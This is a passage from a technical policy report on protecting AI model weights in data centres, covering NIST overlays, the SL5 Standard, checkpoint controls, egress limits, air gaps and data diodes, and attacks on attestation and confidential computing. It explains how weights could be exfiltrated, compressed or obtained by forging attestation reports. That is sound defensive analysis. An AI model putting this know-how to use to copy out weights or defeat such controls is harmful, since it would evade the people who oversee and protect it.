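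In November, NIST (2026) published a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI systems, with an emphasis on agents, and will take comments until 18 December. It should help people who study attacks, but names for attacks cannot fully replace names for incidents, because an operator who has just found an altered file does not yet know which attack took place, or whether there was one. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people, includes updating the agency's general guide to incident response among the areas for future work. Anyone signing a contract before that update should define the reportable events in the contract, and include "an unexplained change to a checkpoint" so that the duty to report does not depend on the cause.

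The Foundation chose a case that excludes inference and shared facilities, which limits what a buyer can take from its analysis. It acknowledges that each extra architecture or form of ownership makes the problem harder. A hospital network renting part of an accelerator needs an analysis that covers most of what the Foundation left out.

### Four attempts to fill the gap

NIST has three relevant projects, and a private group has a fourth.

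| Document | Scope | Status in early December 2026 | Strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-234 | Supercomputers, including those that train AI | Final since May 2026; voluntary outside government | Moderate baseline, relaxed in places for speed |
| SP 800-239 | The computing environment of AI data centres | First draft; comments closed on 25 September | Recommendations, with no set of controls |
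| COSIS | AI systems and their components, in five uses | A concept paper and one outline | Not yet settled |
| SL5 Standard, version 0.1 | AI developers' most valuable models | Preliminary draft of March 2026; voluntary | The strictest, but incomplete |

Only the supercomputer overlay is finished. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* dates its release to 4 May 2026. The overlay adds one control to the moderate baseline, for a total of 288, and adapts 60 of them. Its writers include staff of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, NASA and the Defense Department's supercomputing programme, who know what slows a large machine down. The guidance often differs by zone. For example, login rules are stricter for administrators in the management zone than for users in the zone where their jobs run. An AI data centre could copy this zone-by-zone approach and the instruction to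 clear each accelerator's memory before the next user gets access.

Other parts are written for a scientific laboratory. In the 2025 draft, Guo and colleagues rank the management zone first for detailed logging, the access zone second, and the storage and computing zones last, but in an AI data centre those last two hold the model weights. They also accept that a second site is often too expensive and that a research machine can tolerate a long outage, which a wartime command cannot. The final version, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), keeps the moderate baseline and the same number of adapted controls. The Foundation recommends starting from NIST's high baseline instead, which is the better choice for the facilities this report covers.

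SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson's analysis of AI data centres, has 14 headings for threats and challenges and six for possible solutions, such as stronger monitoring and human approval of critical actions. It does not turn these into numbered controls with values, so it gives no requirements against which to assess compliance. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centre security lacks established standards. NIST does not appear to have published a revision since comments closed.

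The supercomputer work is a rough guide to how long the rest may take. NIST published its threat analysis for supercomputers in 2024 and the finished overlay two years later. If it finishes SP 800-239 in 2027 and keeps the same pace, controls for AI data centres would arrive in about 2029. Political pressure could well speed this up, but a buyer writing a specification now should not wait for them.

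COSIS is a planned series of SP 800-53 overlays. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS in October to follow the executive order on the term "super intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five uses: adapting and using a generative model such as an assistant, using and fine-tuning predictive models, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. NIST issued the concept paper in August 2025 and an outline for predictive models in January 2026. COSIS will cover components such as weights and training data, so the overlay for developers may eventually help with checkpoints, but COSIS is not a specification for an entire AI data centre.

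The SL5 Standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029, and to do so within six months of deciding to. Contributors include staff of Anthropic and OpenAI and a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency. Their involvement makes the draft better informed about what developers can build, but it also means that the companies helped to write their own rules. The task force designed the standard mainly for a company close to automating AI research, so a defence ministry would have to adapt it.

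The two overlays differ sharply on the controls they share. The supercomputer draft says that encrypting traffic inside the machine may not be practical, and accepts a private network as a substitute. The SL5 Standard requires encryption between accelerators, built into the hardware. The supercomputer draft also allows users to run programs they have written themselves, because a list of permitted programs would need constant updating. The SL5 Standard allows only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed to run on the machines that hold the most valuable weights, and moves experiments elsewhere.

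Version 0.1 is strict, but it could not serve as a complete specification. It covers about 40 controls, chosen because they take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. It specifies none from SP 800-53's families for logging, backup and incident response, which it leaves to existing baselines and later versions. It also lets a company's own chief security officer certify the site. The Task Force lists as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with a government's approval. Self-certification may be the only option for a private developer, but a government buyer can and should insist on an outside assessor.

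For now, a buyer has to combine these documents. A sensible order is to start with the baseline that the law or the contract requires, then go through the supercomputer overlay control by control and reject each relaxation that would expose weights, and finally add SL5 measures for the assets that face the strongest attackers.

### Turning "protect checkpoints" into a control

Suppose the intelligence site is fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each. One copy takes up 200 gigabytes. If the run lasts ten days and the software saves a checkpoint every half hour, the site ends up with 480 copies, or 96 terabytes.

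The instruction "protect checkpoints" would not help much, because it does not specify who is responsible or what to test. The usual practice for supercomputers would not help much either. Guo and colleagues describe temporary "scratch" storage that operators deliberately do not back up, and they limit the integrity control to system software, excluding files that users manage. They also observe that intermediate results change often and "have little innate value". This is reasonable for a physics simulation, but in AI training the intermediate result is the model itself.

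The table gives one way to write the requirement. The values are illustrative, and an owner would adjust them to the threat model.

| Part | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of training systems is responsible, and the site security manager checks the work | Signed appointments of two different people |
| Scope | Every saved copy of the weights, whole or partial, including copies on backup media and test machines | A weekly automated search finds no copy missing from the register |
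| Secrecy | Copies exist only in two named stores, encrypted with keys that storage administrators cannot obtain | A storage administrator tries to open a checkpoint and fails |
| Access | Only the training software may save and reload checkpoints; any other use needs approval from two named people | Every other use in the log has two approvals |
| Integrity | The software signs each checkpoint when saving it, and machines refuse any file whose signature does not match | Each quarter, an inspector alters a test copy and the machines reject it |
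| Retention | The site keeps the latest five copies and one from each day, and deletes the others within 24 hours | A daily count of files matches the rule |
| Recovery | The daily copies go to a store that is disconnected except during transfer, and training can restart from one within eight hours | A timed restart each quarter |

Under the retention rule, the site has at most 15 copies left at the end of the run, after deletions. These take up 3 terabytes instead of 96. In an ordinary failure, the site loses up to half an hour of work, because checkpoints are half an hour apart. Eight hours is a generous limit for a restart and suits a site where an outage does little harm. A site supporting military operations would set a much shorter limit.

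The daily copies give intruders more to steal, but the site needs them because the latest five checkpoints span just two hours. If an intruder had been altering the model since the previous day, all five would be bad, and without the daily copies the site would have no clean version to restore. The Foundation advises planning for long "dwell times", the periods that intruders spend inside a system before anyone notices.

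The requirement should state the limit of the integrity test. A valid signature proves only that a file has not changed since the software saved it. If someone poisoned the training data, or a faulty chip miscalculated, the software will still sign the damaged model. The owner therefore needs separate controls on training data and hardware errors.

Most of this table uses existing controls. NIST's moderate baseline includes encryption of stored data, integrity checks and backup, so the owner only has to name checkpoints in the controls' blanks and set the values. The baseline does not include dual authorisation, so an overlay has to add it, as Thiergart and colleagues do for operations on the most valuable weights.

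### Fixed rules or stated outcomes

The checkpoint table consists mostly of fixed rules. A buyer could instead state the outcome, for example that nobody may obtain a usable copy of the weights without authorisation, and let the operator decide how to achieve it.

NIST takes the outcome approach in its draft Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST organises the profile around securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the profile recommends outcomes and priorities and refers readers to other publications for methods, without giving specific instructions. Managers can use such a profile to see what they have neglected, but a buyer would struggle to reject a contractor's work on that basis.

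Fixed rules go out of date, and a rule that suits one design can harm another. The supercomputer overlay exists largely because general rules caused problems on unusual machines, where jobs can run for longer than the time allowed for installing a patch. The rule about keeping five checkpoints could cause similar problems, because a site that could recompute only the lost work after a failure might need far fewer.

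Outcomes have the opposite problem, since two competent engineers can read the same outcome very differently. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the most protected area, low enough to make stealing the weights infeasible within "acceptable time scales", but they let each organisation choose the number. Stealing the 200-gigabyte model would take about 19 days at one megabit per second and about five years at ten kilobits per second, and an operator could defend either time as acceptable.

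A requirement often works better if it sets a number for the outcome and leaves the method open. For example, the contract could require that an intruder controlling every machine inside the data centre would need at least five years to send out the model's weights, and that the operator redo the calculation whenever the model changes. The operator could then choose a slower connection or a different way of saving bandwidth, and an assessor could still check the calculation. Fixed rules are still better where the design makes no difference, such as who approves an export or how soon the operator reports a missing copy.

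The choice also depends on who will assess the operator's answer. An intelligence agency with its own engineers can examine the operator's calculation and challenge it. A hospital network usually can't, and will be safer with fixed rules that an ordinary auditor can check, provided the contract sets a date for revising them.

Both kinds of requirement need evidence more often than an annual audit supplies it. Guo and Tomlinson point out that traditional audits record a system at one moment, while AI systems change constantly through new data and model updates. They want automatic logs wherever data is handled, without slowing the computation. For the checkpoint control, the weekly search and the daily count should therefore run automatically and send their results to the security manager rather than the head of training systems, who has an interest in a clean report.

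## Isolating the network and limiting what can leave

A contract can require that an intruder who controls every machine in the building would still need five years to send out the model's weights. The designer has to meet that requirement through the network's physical layout: which cables leave the building, which way data can travel along them, and how fast. Monitoring software cannot meet it, because an intruder who controls the machines also controls the software on them.

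Two published designs aim to isolate the network and limit what can leave it at SL5, the highest level on RAND's security scale. The SL5 Task Force's design is for companies that develop models, and RAND's narrower one is for facilities that only run them. Neither is binding, so a buyer who wants these protections has to write them into the contract. Both also need detailed engineering before anyone can build from them.

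### A network inside a network

The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, begins with an air gap. The machines that develop, train and run a company's most valuable models share one network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The isolated network cannot host a public service, so the design suits a company that uses its best models mainly for its own research.

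Inside this network are smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves. Any machine that needs the weights, whether for training, inference or research into how the model works, must be in an enclave. Everything else stays outside, including less sensitive models. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may open an interactive session there. A researcher who wants to fix a fault in a training run has to write the fix on the outer network and wait for it to be tested and signed before seeing whether it works. This is slow, but it stops an intruder who takes over the researcher's workstation from simply running a program that copies the weights.

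Training data and software still have to come in from outside. They go first to a physically separate staging area, where automated tools look for malicious content and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting poisoned data is an unsolved research problem. An air gap prevents a live connection, but a harmful file can still cross it. The malware used to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme reached isolated machines this way, probably on a USB drive.

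The outer network can extend to several buildings, including a city office, if each one meets the same physical rules. Traffic between them goes through encryptors, devices at the edge of each site that scramble all data before it leaves. Thiergart and colleagues want two in a row from different suppliers, so that if an attacker knows a flaw in one, the other still protects the data. They require both to meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US federal standard for encryption equipment. American government buyers and their contractors can also get encryptors that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard, and a defence buyer should probably use those.

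This arrangement can hardly be called air-gapped, since its traffic crosses cables that outsiders can reach. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any long-distance link can be safe from the most capable states, and how to provide spares for the encryptors. A well-designed encryptor stops all traffic when it fails, so when two are connected in series, the failure of either cuts the link. An outage would be a nuisance for a research company but could be disastrous for a military command at the start of a war.

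Enclaves have stricter rules. Each one must fit in a single facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and any transfer too large for that limit must go on encrypted drives.

### A facility that only answers questions

In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) listed among the unsolved problems whether a company could keep serving models at all at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, concludes that it could, for a narrow group of users.

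RAND's proposed facility only runs trained models. It is divided into partitions so that an intruder who breaks into one does not gain access to the rest. Data diodes allow data to move in only one direction. A typical diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, and no software can make the sensor transmit. The protocols for passing messages between partitions are formally verified, meaning engineers have proved mathematically that the design meets its specification in every case, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try.

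In a simple version, a question might enter through an inbound diode. A small verified program would check that it contains only text of a permitted length before passing it to the machines that hold the weights. The answer would leave through an outbound diode. Diodes carry no acknowledgements, so the sender cannot confirm that a message arrived and usually adds redundant data that the receiver can use to repair errors.

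Vendors may not mention that an inbound and an outbound diode together make a loop, so an attacker who can submit questions and read the answers may still be able to send instructions in and get data out. Diodes remove unintended routes, but the outbound one still needs a rate limit. A site whose users all work inside can do better by installing only the inbound diode, so that nothing leaves by cable. The proofs are also limited, because they assume that the specification is right and that the chips behave as their makers describe.

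RAND keeps features to a minimum and designs them for this one purpose, down to the circuits. Thiergart likewise argued in the talk that every addition to a system gives attackers more to attack. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

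RAND also says such a facility can be built today with proven technology, although in 2024 it thought nobody could yet achieve SL5. The narrower task probably explains much of the change, since a facility that never trains a model or tests new code is far easier to isolate. But RAND also urges interested parties to start detailed design and prototyping, so a buyer in December 2026 should expect to commission a prototype and pay to correct its mistakes.

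### The administrators' network

A poorly secured management network can defeat either design, because an intruder who reaches the network of baseboard management controllers (BMCs) could switch off or reinstall every server in the building. BMCs have also had serious security flaws, which is another reason to let as few machines as possible reach them.

For a high-security site, separation should mean dedicated switches and cables, because one configuration error on a shared switch with a software partition could join the two networks. Administrators need workstations with no email or web browser, and accounts separate from the organisation's ordinary login system. Separate accounts would have hindered Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that copied victims' password databases and then logged in as staff. Security analysts need the logs from this network, and a data diode can send them out without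 letting any traffic back in.

Equipment suppliers often want to monitor their machines remotely, which can produce more data than expected. If 10,000 servers each send one kilobyte of readings every ten seconds, the total is eight megabits per second. A plausible starting limit for protecting a large model is one megabit per second, so the operator would have to raise the limit or exempt the management network from it. Either choice would let a thief take data out faster. It is better to keep the monitoring on site and apply the limit to every cable that leaves the building.

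### How long a theft would take

An egress limit works even if nobody detects the intruder. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The AI developer Anthropic already uses egress bandwidth controls, among other measures, to protect its model weights against non-state attackers (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Against a state, the limit has to be lower and enforced in hardware that an intruder cannot reconfigure over the network.

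The time it takes to steal a file is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. A model with 500 billion weights at 16 bits each fills one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The table also shows a compressed copy, because Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that weights can be compressed to a sixteenth of their size or less with little lasting damage to the model.

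| Outbound limit | One terabyte of weights | Same weights, 16 times smaller | One-megabyte document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 83 minutes | 0.08 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days | 8 seconds |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 19 months | 13 minutes |

At one megabit per second, defenders might have time to find an intruder during the 93 days needed to transfer the uncompressed copy, but probably not during the six days needed for the compressed one. Making the compressed copy take five years to transfer would require a limit of about three kilobits per second, far slower than an old telephone modem.

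A limit of three kilobits per second is workable because text is small. An answer of 500 tokens takes up about two kilobytes, and the limit allows roughly 32 megabytes a day, enough for a thousand military planners to get 16 answers each. Their questions would not be spread evenly over 24 hours, so the operator should cap the daily total and allow short bursts above the average speed. An intruder who used the whole allowance would block everyone's answers and users would complain, so one who wanted to stay hidden would have to take data more slowly.

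Operators can fit more work under the same limit by sending out less text or compressing it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before the answer leaves the enclave, and combining results inside so that only the conclusions leave. Rinberg and colleagues compressed chat text to about a tenth of its size by using a small language model to predict it. However, the same small model has to run at both ends and produce exactly the same predictions, and tiny numerical differences between machines can make the text impossible to recover.

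Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more radical method, in which a small model outside the protected area sends yes-or-no questions to the large model inside. Only the answers leave, at one bit each. On easier tests, the small model used ten questions to solve 23% to 72% of the problems that it had failed and the large model could solve. On harder tests, the range was 7% to 38%. The small model did nearly as well on the easier tests when it answered its own questions, which means that much of the gain there came from checking its work rather than from the large model. The tests covered mathematics, science and code problems with clear right answers, so it would be rash to use the method for intelligence assessments or drug doses, where a confident wrong answer is hard to spot.

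None of this protects documents. At one megabit per second, an intruder could send out a one-megabyte war plan in eight seconds and about 10,800 such files in a day. Even at ten kilobits per second, sending the plan would take only 13 minutes. Research secrets are smaller still, and Thiergart pointed out that some are only a couple of lines of code. To protect small secrets, an operator has to remove the outbound connection or have every item inspected before release.

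Thiergart and colleagues state that limiting outgoing data assumes the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. Fine-tuning can break that assumption. A common method called low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights unchanged and stores everything new in a small extra file. If an intelligence team adapts a public model this way, that file contains all the secrets. At a limit of ten kilobits per second, copying out an uncompressed 200-gigabyte model would take five years, but a 200-megabyte extra file would take less than two days. The owner should therefore calculate the limit from the smallest file worth stealing.

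### What isolation costs

Developers increasingly train one model across several data centres because a single site may not have enough power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects its sites with dedicated optical fibre, and warn that attackers can intercept traffic on such links.

An egress limit makes training across sites very difficult. In the simplest form of such training, the sites exchange a correction for every weight at every step, which may happen thousands of times a day. Each exchange contains about as much data as the weights themselves, so anyone who had tapped the cable and defeated the encryptors could collect a whole model's worth of data in a single step. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require encrypted drives for large transfers between enclaves, and concede that this may make training across sites infeasible. They offer one speculative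 alternative, in which the sites train separately and synchronise once a day by exchanging drives.

This hardly matters to a government buyer who only runs models or fine-tunes them at one site. A defence cluster with a standby site could send the weights there by courier, because they change only when a new version arrives. The planning documents may change every hour, so they would need an encrypted link.

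Staffing is a more general problem. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said that leading engineers do not want to move to the desert, and that the strict compartments of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. The SL5 Standard permits secure offices in cities, so engineers would not have to move, but they still could not work from home. Since hardware in the largest clusters fails at least daily, the operator needs people on site at night, and one post staffed around the clock takes about five employees. Those employees also have to work without remote help from suppliers or software downloaded from the internet.

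### Patching behind an air gap

Updating software slowly is becoming more dangerous. Researchers and suppliers disclose tens of thousands of new flaws each year, and attackers exploit only a small share of them. Most of the new flaws are in products that a given site does not run, but staff cannot tell which ones matter without an accurate list of the site's software.

Guo and Tomlinson note that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first confirmed attack has fallen sharply since 2018. They add that AI helps attackers quickly develop zero-day attacks, which use flaws that nobody has fixed yet. An isolated site takes longer than most to respond because each patch has to go through staging, testing and signing.

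Isolation makes up for part of this delay. Someone on the internet cannot reach a flaw in an enclave directly, but an employee can, and so can a malicious document or an AI agent that has read one. Boundary equipment, such as the encryptors and the machines that scan incoming files, handles material from outside and gets much less protection from the air gap, so it makes sense to patch it first. A contract might allow 48 hours to fix an exploited flaw in boundary equipment and 30 days to fix one in an enclave, unless an incoming file could trigger it.

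Patching more often can add risk, because each patch is a file from outside. An attacker who has compromised a supplier can put malicious code in an update, and a site that skips testing to save time may install it. Running less software reduces both risks, because an enclave that contains only what its models need will require fewer patches, and its staff can examine each one properly. RAND's fixed software takes this idea furthest, but it will probably be hardest to sustain for the drivers and libraries that run accelerators, which are large and change often.

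### An open connection that nobody noticed

Everything so far assumes that the network is actually isolated. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that environments for testing its models' hacking skills had been connected to the internet when they should have been closed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, places the misconfiguration in Irregular's environment. In September, Anthropic confirmed the error again and announced an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

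The earliest affected tests took place in April, and Anthropic began the review that uncovered them on 23 July. For about three months, neither company knew about the connection, even though Irregular specialises in security. The test environments were separate from Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, and a classified site would have had stricter inspections. But this was an ordinary mistake that could happen wherever one organisation specifies the isolation and another builds it.

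Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It now wants test environments, including those of outside suppliers, to meet the same security standards as its other systems.

A buyer can apply that lesson by testing the network, since a diagram shows only the connections that somebody meant to make. A small device on each internal network, including the management network, could try every hour to contact an outside server run by the owner, which would raise an alarm if anything arrived. Inspectors could also trace each cable that passes through the outer wall and look for wireless equipment, such as a modem that a contractor has fitted to a cooling unit. To check an egress limit, they could send out a dummy file and time it. At one megabit per second, a one-gigabyte file should take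 about two hours and 13 minutes, so if it takes ten minutes, the limit isn't working.

The operator should repeat these tests after every change to the network, and the contract should make one named organisation responsible for them. Otherwise each party may assume that the other has checked.

### Which users can accept an air gap

The intelligence fine-tuning site can operate with a complete air gap because its small team works inside, it needs only one room of machines, and it can tolerate an outage of a few days. New reports can come in through an inbound diode, while finished work leaves on paper or on drives that a second person has checked. With no outbound cable, the site doesn't have to rely on an egress limit to protect its small but very sensitive files.

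*Securing Intelligence*, an MIT report (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), calls air-gapped AI a strategic necessity and mentions military strategy among the uses that raise security concerns. The defence cluster can be cut off from the internet, but planners in several headquarters have to reach it over a classified network. The air gap therefore has to surround that whole network, and an intruder at the headquarters with the weakest security is already inside it. RAND's design suits this case best. The egress limit would protect the developer's weights, but the planning documents would need separate checks on who can retrieve them and how many they can retrieve.

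The hospital service has to stay connected, so the operator cannot air-gap it. An egress limit based on the size of the model would not help, since the weights are public and patient records are small enough to fit under the limit. The operator can still isolate the management network and give each hospital its own connection, so that an intruder in one cannot reach the others. It can also limit the number of patient records instead of the number of bytes. If a ward normally opens 200 records a day, the system could stop at 400 and require a person's approval for more, with an emergency override that staff have to justify afterwards.

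## Trusting the hardware, firmware and suppliers

Isolating a network gives little protection if a server arrives with malicious firmware. Guo and Tomlinson point out that a firmware implant can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks. The operator cannot rely on the server's own report of its integrity, because an intruder may control the software that produces the report. The usual solution starts with a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite.

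### How a machine proves that it is sound

Engineers call that part the root of trust. During manufacture, the chipmaker burns in a secret key unique to the chip. When the machine starts, the root of trust checks the first piece of firmware, that piece checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system.

A high-security site needs each machine to check its code at startup in two ways. Secure boot blocks code that lacks an approved signature. For each piece of code, measured boot records a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit. The site needs both because an old version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature, and the hash shows which version is running.

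Attestation then lets somebody else check the machine. The machine signs the list of hashes with a key derived from the secret in the chip, and a verifier, a program that the model's owner trusts, checks the signed report. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study from IBM and Ohio State University, traced this process on Nvidia's H100 accelerator. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that ends with Nvidia's own, and queries an Nvidia service to find out whether the company has revoked any of them. It then compares the measurements in the GPU's report with a list of approved values that Nvidia publishes, and the check fails if any measurement doesn't match.

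The last step is to release the decryption key. The owner keeps the model encrypted on disk, so a thief who steals the disks cannot read it without the key. The owner leaves the key with a key server, which sends it only to a machine whose report is acceptable.

An air-gapped site cannot reach Nvidia's online services, so staff have to carry in the approved values and the list of revoked certificates, and may learn of a revocation days late. Sound machines can also fail attestation. On some GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, Nvidia permanently switches off faulty memory channels as a repair. This changes the measurements, and Nvidia warns that attestation then fails with certain driver versions, even though nobody has tampered with the GPU. The operator needs a written procedure for such failures so that engineers don't turn off the check to get the cluster running.

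Google's TPU servers instead rely on a separate security chip called Titan, which dotmagazine (2026) describes as the root of trust for the whole server. In every case, attestation proves only that the machine is running the expected code, which may still have undiscovered flaws.

### Following one model from disk to accelerator

Confidential computing protects a model while it is in use, when disk encryption no longer does. It processes data in a hardware-protected area designed to be unreadable to the machine's operator. On a processor, this area is usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the physical server with others. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Nvidia's accelerators have been able to join such an area since the Hopper generation, but only when paired with a processor that supports one of these versions.

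The table follows the weights through a server with Nvidia accelerators.

| Where the weights are | Their form | Who could read them |
|---|---|---|
| On disk | Encrypted | Only a machine that has received the key |
| Inside the processor, in the protected virtual machine | Readable | Any software in that virtual machine |
| In the server's main memory | Encrypted by the processor | Nobody, according to the design |
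| In a staging buffer that the processor and GPU share | Encrypted again, with a temporary key | The operator can copy them but not read them |
| On the connection to the GPU | Encrypted with the same temporary key | The same |
| In the GPU's own memory | Readable | Programs using that GPU, or someone who could probe inside the chip package |
| On NVLink, between GPUs | Readable on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell, its successor | On Hopper, anyone who can tap the link |

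The GPU must hold the weights in readable form to calculate with them, so a firewall in the chip blocks the rest of the server from the GPU's memory. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU also prevents the server's baseboard management controller (BMC) from reading much more than the card's health, and disables a debugging port.

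The temporary keys work with a counter that changes for every message, so the same data is encrypted differently each time it crosses the connection, and an attacker cannot record a message and resend it. The encryption of the server's main memory has no such counter, and researchers have exploited this.

Gu and colleagues tested how well the protections on Nvidia's H100 GPU hold against a hostile operator. They read the whole block of control settings that the GPU exposes to the server. In protected mode, 1,042 fields, or 0.02%, still returned a value, and Nvidia has not published what most of them do. They also found that the contents of commands to the GPU were encrypted but many of the labels around them were not, so a hostile operator could follow what the GPU was doing and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop commands. None of this exposed any weights. However, the team tested one GPU at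 a time and could not assess the software path that ordinary AI programs use, because Nvidia keeps that software closed.

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises up to 98% of normal performance with this protection on. A buyer should measure performance on its own models, since "up to" describes the best case.

### Whom it protects, and what vendors exclude

In a shared facility, confidential computing mainly protects the users and the model's owner from the operator and from other customers. It does not automatically protect them from each other, because the user's questions and the owner's weights are in the same virtual machine, and whoever wrote the software there could copy both. Each side has to inspect that software and agree on its hash before handing anything over. The operator is slightly worse off because it can no longer see what a customer is running.

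A defence ministry that owns the building, the machines and the data gains less from protected memory than a tenant would, but it still benefits because an intruder who takes over an administrator's account cannot read that memory.

Vendors exclude two kinds of attack from what confidential computing protects against. The first is attacks on availability, since an operator can always cut the power. The second is physical attacks, though vendors differ on which ones they exclude. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only "sophisticated" ones, such as opening the chip package. One of their stated goals is to prevent an interposer, a small device fitted into a connection to observe or alter the traffic, from leaking data from the server's main memory. But that memory belongs to the processor, and Intel and AMD do not promise this protection.

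The same confusion appears in independent work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists tamper and replay detection among the properties of its Intel test system. But Intel (2025) states that its memory encryption offers no integrity or anti-replay protection against an attacker with physical access. A specification should quote the processor maker's exclusions, because they limit the protection the whole system can offer.

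### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025 researchers tested that limit with three attacks that each placed an interposer between a memory module and its slot. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed two of them, WireTap and TEE.fail.

| Attack | Tested on | Type of device | Result | Vendors' replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel, older DDR4 memory | Reads traffic only | Attestation keys exposed | Intel: out of scope |
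| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD, older DDR4 memory | Redirects memory addresses | Protection broken on both; on Intel, attacker can read and write protected memory | Intel: out of scope, but a stronger mode on newer chips helps |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD, current DDR5 memory | Reads traffic only; under $1,000 | Intel attestation key and keys inside an AMD virtual machine exposed | Intel: out of scope; AMD: no fix planned |

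TEE.fail matters most because it works on recent servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built the device with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes it as a three-minute attack and notes that the attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel. A dishonest technician at the data centre could well have both physical access and control of the kernel.

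The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so someone watching the memory can learn which encrypted value stands for which real one without breaking the encryption. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes, whereas the server version protects up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes waiting for a hardware fix as unrealistic. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update to existing processors could change the memory encryption.

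The damage spreads well beyond the machine with the device in it. Chuang and colleagues took an attestation key from an Intel server that had passed Intel's own checks as fully up to date. With that key they could sign a false report for any computer. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by using a report from a GPU in a different machine, while their programs ran with no protection.

An attacker therefore does not need to enter the facility. They could buy a similar server, extract its key, and use it to make an unprotected computer appear protected. If that computer can reach the key server, and the key server accepts any genuine Intel machine, it will release the key to the weights. To prevent this, the key server should keep a list of the individual processors in the building and refuse all others. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, and Intel says owners can identify their own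 machines by certificate. *TEE Anchor* goes further and has an organisation vouch for the machines it controls. The key server should also confirm that the processor's report and the GPU's report come from the same server.

A list does not help if one of the listed processors is compromised. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) described a way to extract, using software alone, the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which date from 2021, derive their attestation keys. The secret is fixed in the chip, so the owner cannot replace it if it is stolen. The safe course is to take these processors off the list for sensitive work.

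Despite these results, confidential computing is still useful because it stops an intruder who has broken in over the network, as most intruders do. But the equipment for TEE.fail costs no more than an amateur attacker's entire budget on RAND's scale, so a buyer should not rely on an attestation report alone when deciding whether to place secret weights in somebody else's building.

### Firmware flaws and management controllers

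An attacker who cannot physically modify the hardware may prefer to target the baseboard management controller (BMC). Guo and Tomlinson list known BMC problems ranging from leaked passwords to full remote access through insecure interfaces.

The most serious recent case is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's BMC software, which several server makers use. It let an attacker who could reach the controller skip the login. CISA has added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, according to Cybersecurity News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist*. AMI issued a fix in March 2025, but server makers then had to build it into their own firmware, and operators had to install the update. A separate management network helps protect the controllers until the update is installed.

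Renting out whole servers creates another route for attack, because a customer with full control of a machine may be able to alter its UEFI, the firmware that starts the operating system, and leave an implant that affects the next customer. Between customers, the operator should check the firmware on every chip against approved hashes, including the BMC, the network cards and the storage controllers. Checking only the main processor would miss most of the places an implant could hide.

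### Flipped bits, leftovers and bad arithmetic

Some attacks damage a model without reading it. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly and rapidly accesses the same rows of memory cells, which can disturb neighbouring rows and flip their bits. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to demonstrate Rowhammer on an Nvidia GPU, an A6000 workstation card, and reduced the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%. Nvidia's *Security Notice* (2025) called Rowhammer an industry-wide memory issue.

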